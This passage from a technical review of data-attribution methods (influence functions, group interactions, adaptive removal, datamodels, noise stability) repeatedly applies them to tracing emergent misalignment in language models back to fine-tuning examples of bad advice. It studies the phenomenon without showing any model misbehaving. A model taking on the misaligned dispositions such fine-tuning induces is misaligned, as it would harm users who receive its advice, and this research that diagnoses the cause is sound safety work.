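The same straight line can predict the effect of adding examples. In the regression, the sum predicts that adding two more points at $x=2, y=10$ will raise the slope by 0.8, but it actually rises by only 0.44, from 4 to 4.44. Removing the original pair lowered the slope by 4. Removing points reduces the curvature, so each further loss of weight has more effect than the last, while adding points increases the curvature, so each further addition has less effect. The sum therefore underestimates the effect of removal but overestimates the effect of addition, as Koh and colleagues note.

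If the same pattern held in fine-tuning, scores computed on a misaligned model would underestimate the effect of deleting a block of bad advice and overestimate the effect of adding another like it. Saturation, where adding more bad advice has little further effect, is an extreme case of this overestimation.

### Rescaled influence functions

Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *Rescaled Influence Functions*, correct part of the error while keeping a single score per example. They calculate the Newton estimate for removing each example alone, then sum these estimates. For logistic regression, this multiplies each ordinary influence score by $1/(1-h_i)$, where $h_i$ measures the example's share of the curvature. The extra computation was negligible in their experiments.

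This also suggests why the ordinary sum often ranks groups well. If $h_i$ is similar for most examples, the rescaled scores are roughly a constant multiple of the ordinary ones. The constant is above 1, so the ordinary sum underestimates the effect but keeps the groups in the same order.

In tests on images, sounds and emails, Rubinstein and Hopkins removed between 0.1% and 5% of the training data and refitted a logistic regression each time. The rescaled sum was close to the true effect in nearly every case, while the ordinary sum was usually too small. On a task of telling cats from dogs, the rescaled sum remained accurate, but the ordinary sum didn't rank the groups correctly by effect, because its relation to the true effect depended on how the group was chosen. The two sums were similar only when there were many more examples than parameters or when regularisation was strong.

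The rescaled estimate is still additive, so it can't represent interactions. In the four-point regression, each upper point has $h_i = 0.4$, and rescaling its score from 0.4 to 0.67 gives the correct leave-one-out effect. But the two rescaled scores sum to 1.33, while the true effect of the pair is 4. The sum is too small because each rescaled score accounts only for the curvature lost by removing that one point, and removing both loses more. The theoretical guarantee therefore requires different examples to affect the parameters in nearly unrelated directions. Thousands of pieces of bad career advice have a lot in common, so fine-tuning on them may well violate that condition. Rubinstein and Hopkins also tested only logistic regression.

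### Neural networks and language models

All the logistic regressions above have a convex loss, one that is bowl-shaped and has no separate local minima. Koh and colleagues left open whether their results extend to neural networks, whose loss isn't convex. Later tests have given very different answers.

In *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions*, Basu, You and Feizi (2019) found no significant correlation between the summed estimate and the effect measured by retraining for a small network that recognises handwritten digits. Correcting for dependence between examples improved the estimate considerably for logistic regression but only marginally for the network. Heo and colleagues deliberately tested groups of similar examples on six combinations of dataset and model, from logistic regression to ResNet-9, a small image-recognition network. The rank correlation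 ranged from strong to almost zero.

The effects of random groups are easier to estimate by summing influence scores. *DeGLIF for Label Noise Robust Node Classification using GNNs* (2025) uses summed influence to handle mislabelled data in networks that classify the nodes of a graph. For random groups of up to 200 nodes, it reports correlations above 0.75 between the summed influence and the effect measured by retraining. *Groups Don't Move as One* (Choi, Heo and colleagues, 2026) found that for three models, including ResNet-9, the sum ranked random groups accurately by effect. It predicted the sizes of the effects less well than the same sum multiplied by a factor that accounts for the group's own curvature.

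However, Choi and colleagues compared the sum with the response of a model that must stay close to its present parameters and outputs, not with the result of retraining. Influence functions approximate this constrained response in neural networks. The result therefore supports summing scores to rank random groups, but it doesn't show that the sums accurately predict the effect of retraining. They also found that among groups of equal size, the error tended to be larger when the members' scores varied more. A sum near zero may mean that each member has little effect, or that large opposing effects cancel.

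A prediction for a neural network may be poor because the calculated slope is wrong or because the true response is not linear. In *MAGIC*, Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) separated these causes by computing the slope exactly. Their method works backwards through every step of the training run to find how the query's final value depends on each example's weight, rather than assuming that training has reached a minimum. They fixed the initial parameters and the data order so that only the data differed between runs.

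Adding up influence scores works well for small random groups when the scores use the exact slope. Ilyas and Engstrom fine-tuned Gemma-2B with LoRA on instruction-response examples. When they removed a random 1% of the examples, the rank correlation between predicted and actual test loss was 0.97 for the exact method, while existing methods, including EK-FAC, did no better than guessing. For ResNet-9, the correlation was 0.96 for the exact method and 0.25 for existing methods. The exact method also predicted the size of the loss correctly, whereas the other methods were off by orders of magnitude. In these experiments, most of the error in the usual predictions came from inaccurate slopes rather than from adding up the scores.

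The linear approximation is less accurate for larger groups. When Ilyas and Engstrom removed 20% of the data instead of 1%, the correlation fell, which they attribute to curvature. The retraining test described earlier also removes 20% of the career-advice data, or 1,180 examples. It selects them by score, so they are likely to resemble one another more than a random group would, which also makes the sum less reliable.

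Exact slopes may still be practical for emergent misalignment. Each query takes about three to five times as much computation as the training run, which is a problem mainly when there are thousands of separate queries. Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026) point out in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* that a single backward pass can handle any weighted combination of queries. A misalignment query that combines the answers to all 44 test questions would therefore need only one pass per training run. However, the method requires a training procedure in which small changes to the weights have predictable effects, so some standard procedures must be modified first.

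Summing influence scores to choose new training data overestimates the benefit of adding the chosen group, because the highest-scoring examples tend to be alike. Heo and colleagues used ordinary influence scores to pick 13,534 examples, 5% of a pool of about 270,000, for fine-tuning the language model Llama-3.1-8B. Across seven tasks, the resulting models scored 57.3 on average, compared with 63.0 for a random selection and 66.9 for a method that penalised overlap between examples. On a set of school mathematics problems, selecting by ordinary influence scores gave 19%, compared with 47% for random selection.

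Ranking examples by influence score can identify a group whose removal has a large effect, even if nobody knows how accurately the summed scores predict that effect. In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained language models with 67 million parameters on Wikipedia text and asked which sentences had taught them each of 15 grammatical patterns. For each pattern, they set aside sentences that contained it, removed the 60,000 most influential of the rest, about 2.5% of the text, and retrained from scratch. Accuracy on new test sentences fell further than it did after removing a matched random group, for every pattern and in all five models. The median difference was about 12 percentage points. The summed scores do not predict how many points of accuracy a group is worth, because Dai and colleagues divided each score by a measure of the size of the example's gradient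 to stop sentences with large gradients from dominating the ranking. They had to retrain the models to measure the loss in accuracy.

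## Redundancy and interaction between examples

Summing influence scores does not account for how removing one example can change the effect of removing another. Linear regression has an exact formula for the effect of removing any group of examples, so researchers can use it to see where the sum is wrong and to evaluate methods for correcting it.

### Leverage and cross-leverage

The leverage $h_i$ of example $i$ is the amount by which the model's prediction for that example rises when its label rises by 1. It lies between 0 and 1, and it is high for examples with unusual features, because few other examples constrain the fit there. The cross-leverage $h_{ij}$ is the amount by which the prediction for example $i$ rises when the label of example $j$ rises by 1. It can be positive, negative or zero. Two identical examples have a cross-leverage equal to their leverage.

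The query here is the model's prediction at some test point. Let $b_i$ be how much the query rises when the label of example $i$ rises by 1, and let $r_i$ be the model's error on example $i$ (the prediction minus the label). The influence score predicts that removing example $i$ changes the query by $b_i r_i$, but the true change is $b_i r_i/(1-h_i)$.

The difference between influence scores and exact leave-one-out effects matters most when a point's leverage is close to 1. Huang, Burt and colleagues (2024), in *Approximations to worst-case data dropping*, fitted a line to 1,000 points that followed a slope of about −1, plus one outlier at $x = y = 10^6$. The outlier alone changed the fitted slope to nearly +1. But the line passed almost exactly through the outlier, so its error was tiny, and the influence scores ranked an ordinary point above it. The outlier ranked first when points were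 ordered by their exact leave-one-out effects.

For groups, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Most Influential Subset Selection*, prove that removing $S$ changes the query by

$$\Delta(S) = b_S^\top\,(I - M_S)^{-1}\,r_S.$$

Here $b_S$ and $r_S$ list $b_i$ and $r_i$ for the members of the group, and $M_S$ is a matrix with their leverages on the diagonal and their cross-leverages everywhere else. Replacing $M_S$ with zero gives the sum of the influence scores. Keeping only its diagonal gives the sum of the exact leave-one-out effects, so any error in this second sum comes from omitting the cross-leverages.

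For two examples the formula becomes

$$\Delta(i,j)=\frac{(1-h_j)\,b_ir_i+(1-h_i)\,b_jr_j+h_{ij}\,(b_ir_j+b_jr_i)}{(1-h_i)(1-h_j)-h_{ij}^2}.$$

If the cross-leverage $h_{ij}$ is zero, this is the sum of the two separate effects. Otherwise, its square in the denominator makes the fraction larger, which Hu and colleagues call amplification. It also adds a term to the numerator that can offset the separate effects, which they call cancellation.

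### Amplification

Amplification makes the effect of removing a group much larger than the sum of the separate effects. It is easiest to calculate for identical examples. Suppose a dataset contains $c$ copies of an example with leverage $h$, and let $v = br$ be the influence-score estimate for one copy. Removing one copy changes the query by $v/(1-h)$. Removing all of them takes away $c$ times the push and $c$ times the leverage, so the query changes by $cv/(1-ch)$. The ratio of the two is

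$$\frac{c\,(1-h)}{1-ch}.$$

With $h = 0.2$ and four copies, removing all four has $4 \times 0.8/0.2 = 16$ times the effect of removing one. If the effects were additive, it would have 4 times the effect. The true change from removing all four is $20v$, but the influence scores sum to $4v$ and the leave-one-out effects sum to $5v$. Measuring each single effect exactly therefore reduces the error only from $16v$ to $15v$.

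The same calculation shows what happens as the copies go one by one:

| Copies removed | Total effect, relative to removing one | Effect of the latest removal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2.67 | 1.67 |
| 3 | 6 | 3.33 |
| 4 | 16 | 10 |

Removing the last copy changes the fit more than removing the first three together. Any remaining copy holds the fit in place, so the copies are redundant. The ratio has no upper limit, because its denominator approaches zero as $h$ approaches $1/c$, where the copies alone determine the fit in their direction. The formula also explains the four-point regression from the earlier sections. Its two upper points each have a leverage of 0.4, so removing both has $2 \times 0.6/0.2 = 6$ times the effect of removing one.

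Examples can be redundant without being identical. Huang and colleagues consider a regression through the origin with two outliers at the same large $x$, whose labels differ by a fixed amount. As $x$ grows, the effect of removing either outlier shrinks to zero, because the other keeps the slope near 1. Removing both changes the slope by an amount that approaches the difference between 1 and the slope of the remaining data, so the leave-one-out effects do not reveal the pair's joint effect.

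Fine-tuning a language model has no exact formula of this kind, but the one-step Newton estimate from the previous section has the same structure, with shares of the curvature in place of leverage. To the extent that this estimate holds, similar training examples should amplify one another. For this reason alone, thousands of pieces of bad career advice could each have a negligible leave-one-out effect.

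### Cancellation

Cancellation means that adding a member to a group makes the group's effect smaller. The simplest case is a straight line with an intercept, fitted to four points: $(-2, 1)$, $(-1, 0)$, $(1, 0)$ and $(2, -5)$. The query is the line's height at $x = 0$, which is −1 when all four points are present.

| Points removed | Change in the query |
|---|---|
| $x=-2$ | +0.29 |
| $x=-1$ | +0.08 |
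| $x=1$ | −0.85 |
| $x=2$ | +1.14 |
| $x=-2$ and $x=2$ | +1.00 |
| $x=-1$ and $x=2$ | +1.33 |
| $x=-2$ and $x=-1$ | +6.00 |

Removing either end point raises the prediction at the query point, but removing both raises it less than removing the right one ($x = 2$) alone. The cross-leverage between the end points is −0.15. With all the data present, the line passes 0.4 above the left end point, so removing that point lets the line rise. Removing the right end point tilts the line so that it passes 0.29 below the left one. The left end point then pulls the line up, so removing it as well lowers the prediction.

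Two examples that each raise the query when removed can cancel in this way only if the model has at least two parameters, and a fine-tuned model has millions. With a single parameter, their effects lie along the same line and add.

The last row of the table shows amplification in the same data. The two left-hand points have a cross-leverage of 0.45, which reduces the denominator of the pair formula from 0.23 to 0.025. Removing either point alone has a small effect, and the two effects sum to 0.36. When both are removed, the fit becomes the steep line through the other two points, and the prediction at the query rises by 6.

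### Why the top-ranked examples can miss the most influential group

Most influential subset selection is the problem of finding the group of at most $k$ examples whose removal changes the query the most. Researchers usually approximate it by taking the $k$ examples with the highest scores. In the four-point data, the end points have the two highest leave-one-out effects, but removing them changes the query a sixth as much as removing the best pair would, even though every score is exact. This happens because each left-hand point hides the importance of the other, which statisticians call masking.

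Hu and colleagues prove that amplification and cancellation can each make a ranking by exact single effects fail. For amplification, they take two clusters of identical examples with different leverages and show that some choice of labels gives the lower-leverage cluster the larger single effects but the other cluster the larger group effect. For cancellation, a single non-zero cross-leverage between two examples is enough. They chose the query to make the proofs tractable, so although the results also hold for a range of nearby queries, the theorems don't establish how often the ranking fails.

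Huang and colleagues looked for failures in data that could arise without an adversary. One dataset had 1,000 ordinary points and a distant cluster of ten. The fitted slope was 0.52 with the cluster and −0.99 without it. Choosing ten points to remove by influence score, or by exact leave-one-out effect, gave a mixture of cluster points and ordinary ones. The predicted sign of the slope stayed the same, and so did the actual sign after refitting without those points. Anyone relying on either ranking would have wrongly concluded that removing 1% of the data could not reverse the result.

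The retraining test for emergent misalignment also removes the examples with the highest scores. The drop in misalignment it measures is a lower bound on the drop from removing the most influential group of that size. If removing the top-scoring fifth of the bad advice lowers the misalignment rate slightly, removing a different fifth might lower it a great deal.

### Rescoring after each removal

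The adaptive greedy algorithm removes the example with the highest score, refits the model, rescores the remaining examples and repeats until it has removed $k$ examples. In the four-point data it removes $x = 2$ first. By the new scores, removing $x = -2$ would now lower the query and removing $x = -1$ would raise it, so the algorithm removes $x = -1$ next and reaches +1.33 instead of +1.00. Hu and colleagues prove that rescoring solves the two-example problem under cancellation, as long as the most influential single example belongs to the best pair. In the dataset with the distant cluster, rescoring selected exactly the ten cluster points.

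Hu and colleagues also compared the adaptive algorithm with a single ranking on less contrived data: concrete strength (linear regression), simulated waveforms (logistic regression) and handwritten digits (a small neural network). Averaged over test examples, the adaptive algorithm found a more influential group in all three settings and at every group size. In an artificial dataset with two clusters of 50 examples whose labels erred in opposite directions, the advantage came from groups larger than one cluster. For smaller groups, the methods performed about equally.

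This requires many more training runs. Choosing $k$ of $N$ examples by exact leave-one-out effects takes roughly $kN$ runs in general, though linear regression has a shortcut. Choosing a fifth of the career advice this way would take more than six million fine-tuning runs. Recomputing influence scores instead takes one run per removal, or 1,180 runs, which must be done in sequence. Repeating every step with several seeds would multiply the number of runs.

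Even the experiment on digits, with 5,000 training images, 50 test images and groups of up to 50, would have needed around 10,000 retrainings. Hu and colleagues reduced the computation by removing five images at a time and by starting each new model from the previous one's parameters, which cut training from 30 passes over the data to 8. The evaluation still took about 28 hours. Both shortcuts have drawbacks for studying emergent misalignment. A batch of high-scoring examples may contain the redundancy that rescoring is meant to detect, and larger batches make this more likely. A model that starts from misaligned parameters may also stay misaligned after further training without the removed examples, so it may not show how a model that never saw them would behave.

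### The limits of adaptive search

The adaptive algorithm can't restore a point it has removed. In the four-point data it never finds the pair worth +6.00, because it first removes $x = 2$, which is not in that pair. Konrad and Kuschnig give a similar five-point example in which the most influential single point is not in the most influential group of three. They attribute the failure to the algorithm's assumption that the most influential group of each size contains the most influential group of every smaller size.

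They could check how often this assumption fails because they found a way to compute the best group exactly for a regression with one coefficient of interest. It uses the ratio described earlier, $W(S)/G(S)$, which is the sum of the removed points' scores $w_i$ divided by the curvature that remains. Let $c_i$ be the curvature that point $i$ supplies. The method starts with a guess $\eta$ for the best achievable change, ranks the points by $w_i + \eta c_i$, takes the top $k$, resets $\eta$ to the change that this group produces, and repeats until the group stops changing. A ranking can therefore find the best group, but it has to include each point's curvature as well as its score, and the right weight on curvature depends on the size of the group. The calculation usually took three rounds, and under 200 milliseconds for a group of 100,000 among a million points.

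In seven randomised trials of microcredit, the best group the exact method found at one size was often not contained in the best group at a larger size. The adaptive algorithm usually came close to the largest achievable change in the estimated effect of the loans, but with a different set of people. It did worse in the Mongolian trial when searching for groups that lower the estimate. The best group there changed abruptly at one size, but the algorithm kept building on its earlier choices and fell further behind as the groups grew.

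By contrast, Huang and colleagues found no realistic case in which rescoring with exact single effects failed. The two findings are compatible because Huang and colleagues counted the search as a success if it found any small group that reversed the sign of the result, even if another group had a larger effect. Adaptive search seems fairly dependable for estimating how much a few examples could change the result, but less dependable for identifying which examples are responsible. An investigator who wants to know what kind of bad advice caused misalignment needs to identify those examples.

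The exact method doesn't extend to fine-tuning because it requires a group's effect to be a ratio of two sums, and no such expression exists for language models. A general guarantee for greedy search also looks unlikely. Greedy search is guaranteed to achieve at least 63% of the best possible result when returns diminish, meaning that an example never adds more to a group than it would to a smaller part of that group. The copies above break this condition, since the last removal has the largest effect. Hu and colleagues argue from a second-order approximation that the condition will rarely hold, and they expect even approximate solutions to be hard to find.

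### Correcting the parameter shift

Adding interactions to the influence estimate itself takes less compute because it requires no retraining. The summed estimate uses one linear approximation for how the parameters change when the group is removed and another for how that change affects the query. Basu and colleagues correct the parameter approximation by expanding the trained parameters as a power series in the group's weight and keeping the first two terms. The second term depends on the group's own curvature, so it includes a contribution from every pair of examples in the group.

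In linear regression, the matrix $(I-M_S)^{-1}$ equals the infinite series $I + M_S + M_S^2 + \dots$. Hu and colleagues show that the summed influence scores keep only the first term, while the second-order estimate keeps the first two. For the four copies, each with a leverage of 0.2, the full series is $1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + \dots = 5$, and the first two terms add up to 1.8. The second-order estimate of the change is therefore $7.2v$, compared with $4v$ from the summed scores and a true change of $20v$. The correction works well when the group supplies a modest share of the curvature, but it recovers little of the missing change when redundancy is extreme.

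In logistic regression on handwritten digits, Basu and colleagues found that the correction helped most where this reasoning predicts an effect. For random groups containing more than 36% of the data, it almost always raised the correlation with retraining results by over 40%. For groups drawn from a single digit, it raised the correlation by at least 15% at every group size.

They also used the pairwise terms to search for the most influential group directly, by optimising over all the examples at once. The groups they found had more influence than the top-ranked examples, especially when the groups were large. But they measured influence with the same second-order estimate that the search maximised, so the comparison doesn't show that removing those groups and retraining would have a larger effect.

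### Interaction-aware influence functions

Heo and colleagues keep the straight-line estimate of the parameter shift and correct the query's response to it. Write $u_i = H^{-1}\nabla L(z_i,\theta^*)$, so that removing example $i$ shifts the parameters by about $u_i/N$, and let $u_S$ be the sum of $u_i$ over the group. If $H_f$ is the curvature of the query, the estimated change from removing the group is

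$$\frac{1}{N}\nabla f(\theta^*)^\top u_S + \frac{1}{2N^2}\,u_S^\top H_f\,u_S.$$

The first term is the ordinary sum. The second contains a term $\kappa(i,j) = u_i^\top H_f u_j$ for every ordered pair of members, including each member paired with itself. Adding the examples instead of removing them reverses the parameter shift. This changes the sign of the first term but not the second, because the shift appears twice in the second.

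If the query curves upwards, $\kappa$ is positive for two similar examples, which shift the parameters in the same direction, and negative for two opposed examples, which shift them in opposite directions. Suppose the query is $\theta^2$ and a model has $\theta = 10$. Two similar examples each raise $\theta$ by 1, while in an opposed pair one example raises it by 1 and the other lowers it by 1. The table compares the joint change in the query with the sum of the separate changes.

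| Examples | Action | Sum of separate changes | Joint change | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar | Remove both | −38 | −36 | +2 |
| Similar | Add a copy of both | +42 | +44 | +2 |
| Opposed | Remove both | +2 | 0 | −2 |
| Opposed | Add a copy of both | +2 | 0 | −2 |

Whether a positive interaction amounts to redundancy depends on whether the examples lower or raise the loss. If two similar examples each lower it, adding both lowers it by less than the sum of their separate effects, so they are partly redundant. If each raises it, adding both raises it by more than that sum, so they reinforce each other. For two-class logistic regression, Heo and colleagues prove that examples with similar inputs interact positively if they have the same label and negatively if their labels differ. By analogy, two bad answers to nearly the same question would count as similar, while a bad answer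 and a good one would count as opposed.

The misalignment query combines the probabilities of many answers, some with positive weights and some with negative ones, so it may curve downwards in some directions. In those directions, the signs in the table reverse. The similarity of two pieces of bad advice therefore does not by itself determine whether this term is positive or negative.

This correction and the earlier one capture different interactions. In the regression examples above, the query is a prediction that depends linearly on the parameters, so $H_f$ is zero and the interaction-aware estimate equals the sum of the ordinary influence scores. It gives $4v$ for the four copies and misses amplification and cancellation entirely. A correction to the parameter shift alone misses the curvature of the query.

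The two corrections also differ in how well they suit neural networks. Heo and colleagues point out that a network's loss has many low points, so its trained parameters may not change smoothly as a group's weight changes, and a second-order expansion of the change in parameters can be unstable. The query, however, is a smooth function of the parameters even in a network.

### Tests of the interaction-aware estimate

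For the six combinations of dataset and model from the previous section, Heo and colleagues compared this estimate with the results of retraining. Three were small networks or logistic regression on images of digits and clothing, two were small networks predicting the strength of concrete and the severity of Parkinson's symptoms, and one was ResNet-9 on photographs. They formed each group from a randomly chosen example and its nearest neighbours, measured by the model's outputs. Most groups had 400 examples, and those for the concrete data had 100. They then retrained the model without each group and measured its average loss on held-out data.

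The interaction-aware estimate had the highest rank correlation with the measured effects in all six cases, exceeding the ordinary sum's by up to 0.67. All the groups for a given dataset were the same size, so differences in size can't have inflated these correlations. Adding the parameter-shift correction of Basu and colleagues either made little difference or lowered the correlation substantially. However, the query was always a held-out loss, which suits a method based on the query's curvature. Rank correlation also doesn't test whether the estimated effects have the right magnitude.

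The same estimate can guide the choice of new training data. The procedure adds one example at a time and lowers a candidate's priority if it resembles those already chosen. After each choice, it updates a running total of the chosen examples' shifts, so it doesn't need to retrain the model. In a test on small image classifiers, selecting by ordinary influence scores filled small training sets with a few classes and did worse than random selection. The interaction-aware procedure chose sets about as varied as random ones and produced a lower test loss.

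The interaction-aware procedure is the method that penalised overlap in the Llama-3.1-8B experiment described in the previous section. It did better than random selection on all seven tasks, while ordinary influence scores did worse than random on six. On school mathematics, however, it scored 53%, while two methods that simply chose text similar to the target task scored about 58%. The interaction term added almost no computing time, as both influence methods took about 31 GPU-hours in total.

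These results show that avoiding overlap improves a selected training set. They are weaker evidence that $\kappa$ measures interactions correctly in a language model, because the experiment compared finished models and did not check the predicted effects of particular groups against retraining. None of the experiments on subset selection, adaptive search or second-order influence measured misalignment. An influence calculation for emergent misalignment could include the pairwise term with little extra computation, but only retraining without the selected groups would show whether it finds sets of bad advice that a ranking of single examples misses.

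## Estimating effects from models retrained on random subsets

A datamodel is a function that predicts a trained model's behaviour based on which examples were in its training set. Researchers fit it to the results of many real training runs, each on a different random subset of the data. This method needs no gradients or Hessian, but it takes far more computation than estimating influence scores. The same runs can also reveal interactions between examples that a sum of influence scores leaves out.

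### Fitting a datamodel

Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Datamodels*, developed the method for image classifiers. It has four steps:

1. Draw a random subset of the training set, for example half of it.
2. Train a model on that subset and record its behaviour as a number.
3. Repeat this many times with new subsets.
4. Fit a linear function, $\hat v(S) = \theta_0 + \sum_{i \in S}\theta_i$, that predicts the number from which examples were present, and test it on subsets left out of the fit.

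The fit minimises the squared error plus a penalty on the total size of the coefficients $\theta_i$. This penalty, known as the lasso, sets many small coefficients to exactly zero. Without the penalty, a datamodel fitted to 300,000 training runs predicted results for new subsets less accurately than one fitted with it to 10,000 runs.

Ilyas and colleagues measured the margin on one test image, which is the network's raw score for the correct class minus its highest raw score for any other class. They preferred this to recording whether the answer was right, because a right-or-wrong outcome doesn't show how confident the network was and is poorly suited to a linear fit.

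They trained 300,000 small networks on random halves of CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 training images in ten classes, and fitted a separate datamodel for each of the 10,000 test images. On new random halves, the correlation between predicted and actual margins was above 0.99. Pooling all the test images raises this correlation, because some images have much higher margins than others. They also plotted some images individually, and the predictions followed the actual margins closely for those too.

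Predicting the effect of removing a chosen group is harder, because such a group differs greatly from a random half of the training set. Ilyas and colleagues removed groups of 10 to 1,280 images, picked by influence score, similarity to the test image or datamodel coefficient, and retrained. The correlation between predicted and actual effects was 0.96. For about half of the test images, they could use the datamodel to find 0.4% of the training set whose removal made the network misclassify the image. A linear function therefore predicts group effects well in this setting, although the largest groups contained only 2.6% of the data. Ilyas and colleagues say they have very little justification for expecting linearity.

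Each network took 17 seconds to train. If each fine-tuning run took ten minutes, 300,000 runs would take one processor nearly six years. However, the same runs can be used to model any number of outcomes, so a datamodel of emergent misalignment could cover all 44 test questions without further training.

### What a coefficient measures

*Understanding Influence Functions and Datamodels via Harmonic Analysis* (Saunshi, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) proves that if each example enters the subset independently with probability $p$, the best-fitting coefficient $\theta_i$ without a penalty is the average change in behaviour from adding example $i$ to a random subset of the others. This average is the value at $t = p$ of the curve $g_i(t)$ described earlier. The right-hand end of that curve is the leave-one-out effect, and the curve's average over $t$ is the Shapley value.

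When each run trains on a random half of the examples, an example's coefficient is essentially the mean outcome of the runs that included it minus the mean outcome of the runs that didn't. Every run contributes to the estimate for every example, unlike in leave-one-out retraining.

The coefficients can change greatly with the share of data in each subset. The table gives the coefficient of each example at three values of $p$ for the five invented datasets from earlier, each with 100 examples and a total effect of 40 points.

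| How the 40 points arise | $p = 5\%$ | $p = 50\%$ | $p = 95\%$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| One example does everything | 40 for one, 0 for the rest | 40 for one, 0 for the rest | 40 for one, 0 for the rest |
| Each example adds 0.4 points | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Any 5 examples suffice | 7.2 | 0 | 0 |
| At least 50 must be present | 0 | 3.2 | 0 |
| All 100 must be present | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Random subsets reveal a threshold only if the number of relevant examples they contain is often close to it. If any 5 examples are enough to cause misalignment, a random half of the data always contains enough, and the datamodel gives every example a coefficient of about zero. Ilyas and colleagues give the example of a photograph of a plane against a blue sky. If the subsets are nearly complete, they all contain enough similar photographs, so no single one gets much weight even when their total effect is large.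 Smaller subsets reveal such groups but make it harder to estimate the contribution of a few rare examples. For one test image, a datamodel fitted using random 10% subsets of CIFAR-10 revealed a set of near-duplicates that one fitted using random 50% subsets did not.

Two features of the original method make it unsuitable for a cause spread evenly over many examples. First, Ilyas and colleagues drew subsets of equal size. If each of 100 examples adds 0.4 points to the misalignment rate, every subset of 50 gives the same rate, and the regression has no variation to fit. The sizes have to vary, as they do when each example is included independently. Second, they fit the regression with the lasso, which would set thousands of tiny coefficients to zero even if together they accounted for all the misalignment.

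### The linear datamodeling score

*TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) defined the linear datamodeling score, which uses random subsets to grade other attribution methods. An evaluator trains a model on each of many random subsets, usually halves of the training set, and records its behaviour. For each subset, the evaluator adds up the scores that the attribution method gives to the examples in it. The linear datamodeling score is the rank correlation between these sums and the recorded behaviour, averaged over test examples.

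Estimating this correlation takes only about 100 to 500 models, whereas fitting an accurate datamodel may take tens or hundreds of thousands. Park and colleagues therefore treat the datamodel as the standard that faster methods should aim to match. Their method, TRAK, approximates the network with a linear model built from its gradients, then applies the Newton formula for logistic regression to that model. It scored as well as datamodels on two tasks, using between a hundredth and a thousandth of the computation.

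A high linear datamodeling score shows that summing individual scores ranks random subsets in roughly the right order, but not that the method identifies the effect of any single example. Bae and colleagues varied the subset size and found that the correlation dropped sharply for every method they tested when each subset left out only one example.

The main objection to the score is that it assumes the effects of training examples add up. *Daunce* (2025), which proposes another attribution method, states this assumption openly. The evaluator reduces each method's output to one number per example before testing it, so a method that models interactions gets no credit for them. Heidari and colleagues illustrate this with four groups of training data. A model succeeds if it has trained on group 1 or 2 and also on group 3 or 4. By symmetry, each group has a Shapley value of 1/4, so every pair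 of groups sums to 1/2, even though four of the six pairs succeed and two fail. Even exact Shapley values can't predict which pairs will succeed, and the score is undefined because the sums never vary.

The same loss appeared in real training runs. On one of their reasoning tasks, with eight groups of training data, Heidari and colleagues used a nonlinear model to predict outcomes from the subsets. Its direct predictions had a rank correlation of 0.74 with the actual outcomes. When they reduced the model to one Shapley value per group and summed those values, the correlation was 0.39.

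A low linear datamodeling score on emergent misalignment could therefore mean either that the influence scores are inaccurate, or that they are accurate but the examples interact too strongly for any sum of scores to predict the misalignment well. Telling these apart requires an estimate of how well the best possible sum would predict it.

### The error of the best linear fit

Saunshi and colleagues show exactly what a linear fit leaves out. Their method rewrites the outcome as a sum of uncorrelated terms, one for each group of examples. Let $z_i$ be 1 if example $i$ is in the subset and 0 otherwise, and define

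$$u_i = \frac{z_i - p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}},$$

which has an average of 0 and a variance of 1. Any outcome can then be written as

$$v = \sum_{A} \hat v_A \prod_{i \in A} u_i,$$

where the numbers $\hat v_A$ are the Fourier coefficients. The sum has the same kinds of term as the expansion with the constants $c_A$ introduced earlier, but here the terms are uncorrelated across random subsets, so the squares of their coefficients add up to the mean square of the outcome.

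Let $B_k$ be the sum of $\hat v_A^2$ over all groups of $k$ examples. The best linear fit keeps the constant and the terms for single examples exactly as they are, with $\theta_i = \hat v_{\{i\}}/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. Its mean squared error is

$$B_2 + B_3 + B_4 + \dots,$$

which is the total weight of all the interactions.

In the earlier pair of redundant examples, either one raises the misalignment rate from 0 to 10 points, and both together have the same effect. If random subsets include each example with probability one half, the average rate is 7.5 points. The Fourier coefficient is 2.5 for each example and −2.5 for the pair. A linear fit estimates that each example adds 5 points, so it predicts a rate of 2.5 with neither present, 7.5 with one and 12.5 with both. Each prediction is off by 2.5 points, so the mean squared error is 6.25, which is the square of the pair's coefficient.

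If the two examples are jointly necessary instead, the pair's coefficient is +2.5. The fit's constant also changes, but each example still gets 5 points and the error is still 6.25. The error of a linear datamodel therefore measures how much the examples interact at that value of $p$, but it doesn't distinguish redundancy from joint necessity.

### Measuring the error without fitting a datamodel

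Fitting a datamodel to find this error can take a number of runs proportional to the number of examples. Saunshi and colleagues found a way to estimate the error directly, using a number of runs that depends on the required precision and not on the size of the dataset.

They train models on pairs of related subsets. The first subset, $S$, is random. To make the second, $S'$, they go through the examples one by one. With probability $\rho$ an example keeps its status from $S$, in or out, and otherwise they draw its status afresh. They then multiply the outcomes of the two models and average over many pairs. Call this average $h(\rho)$. A term involving $k$ examples contributes to it only to the extent that all $k$ statuses carry over, so

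$$h(\rho) = B_0 + B_1\rho + B_2\rho^2 + B_3\rho^3 + \dots$$

This quantity is the noise stability of the outcome. We can estimate $B_0$ and $B_1$ by measuring $h(\rho)$ at a few small values of $\rho$ and fitting a quadratic. At $\rho = 1$ the two subsets are identical and $h(1)$ is the sum of all the weights, so subtracting $B_0$ and $B_1$ leaves the weight of the interactions. For the redundant pair, $h(\rho) = 56.25 + 12.5\rho + 6.25\rho^2$, so the remainder is 6.25, as before.

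Saunshi and colleagues tried the test on 10,000 images from CIFAR-10. They trained 36,000 networks on random halves, with ten seeds for each subset, and estimated the error for the margins of 1,000 test images. The normalised residual (the interaction weight divided by $h(1)$) was below 0.1 for almost half of these images. The linear fit was best for images that the networks got confidently right or wrong, and much worse for images near the boundary between two classes. The estimates were somewhat noisy, since those made with different values of $\rho$ had a rank correlation of only about 0.8 with the original estimates.

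The figure of 0.1 may overstate how good the fit is, because $h(1)$ includes the square of the average outcome. For the redundant pair, the normalised residual is $6.25/75$, or 0.08, which would put it among the well-fitted cases even though the interaction accounts for a third of the variation between subsets (6.25 out of 18.75). A large average margin also lowers the residual without making the examples more additive, which may partly explain why confident predictions appeared to fit best.

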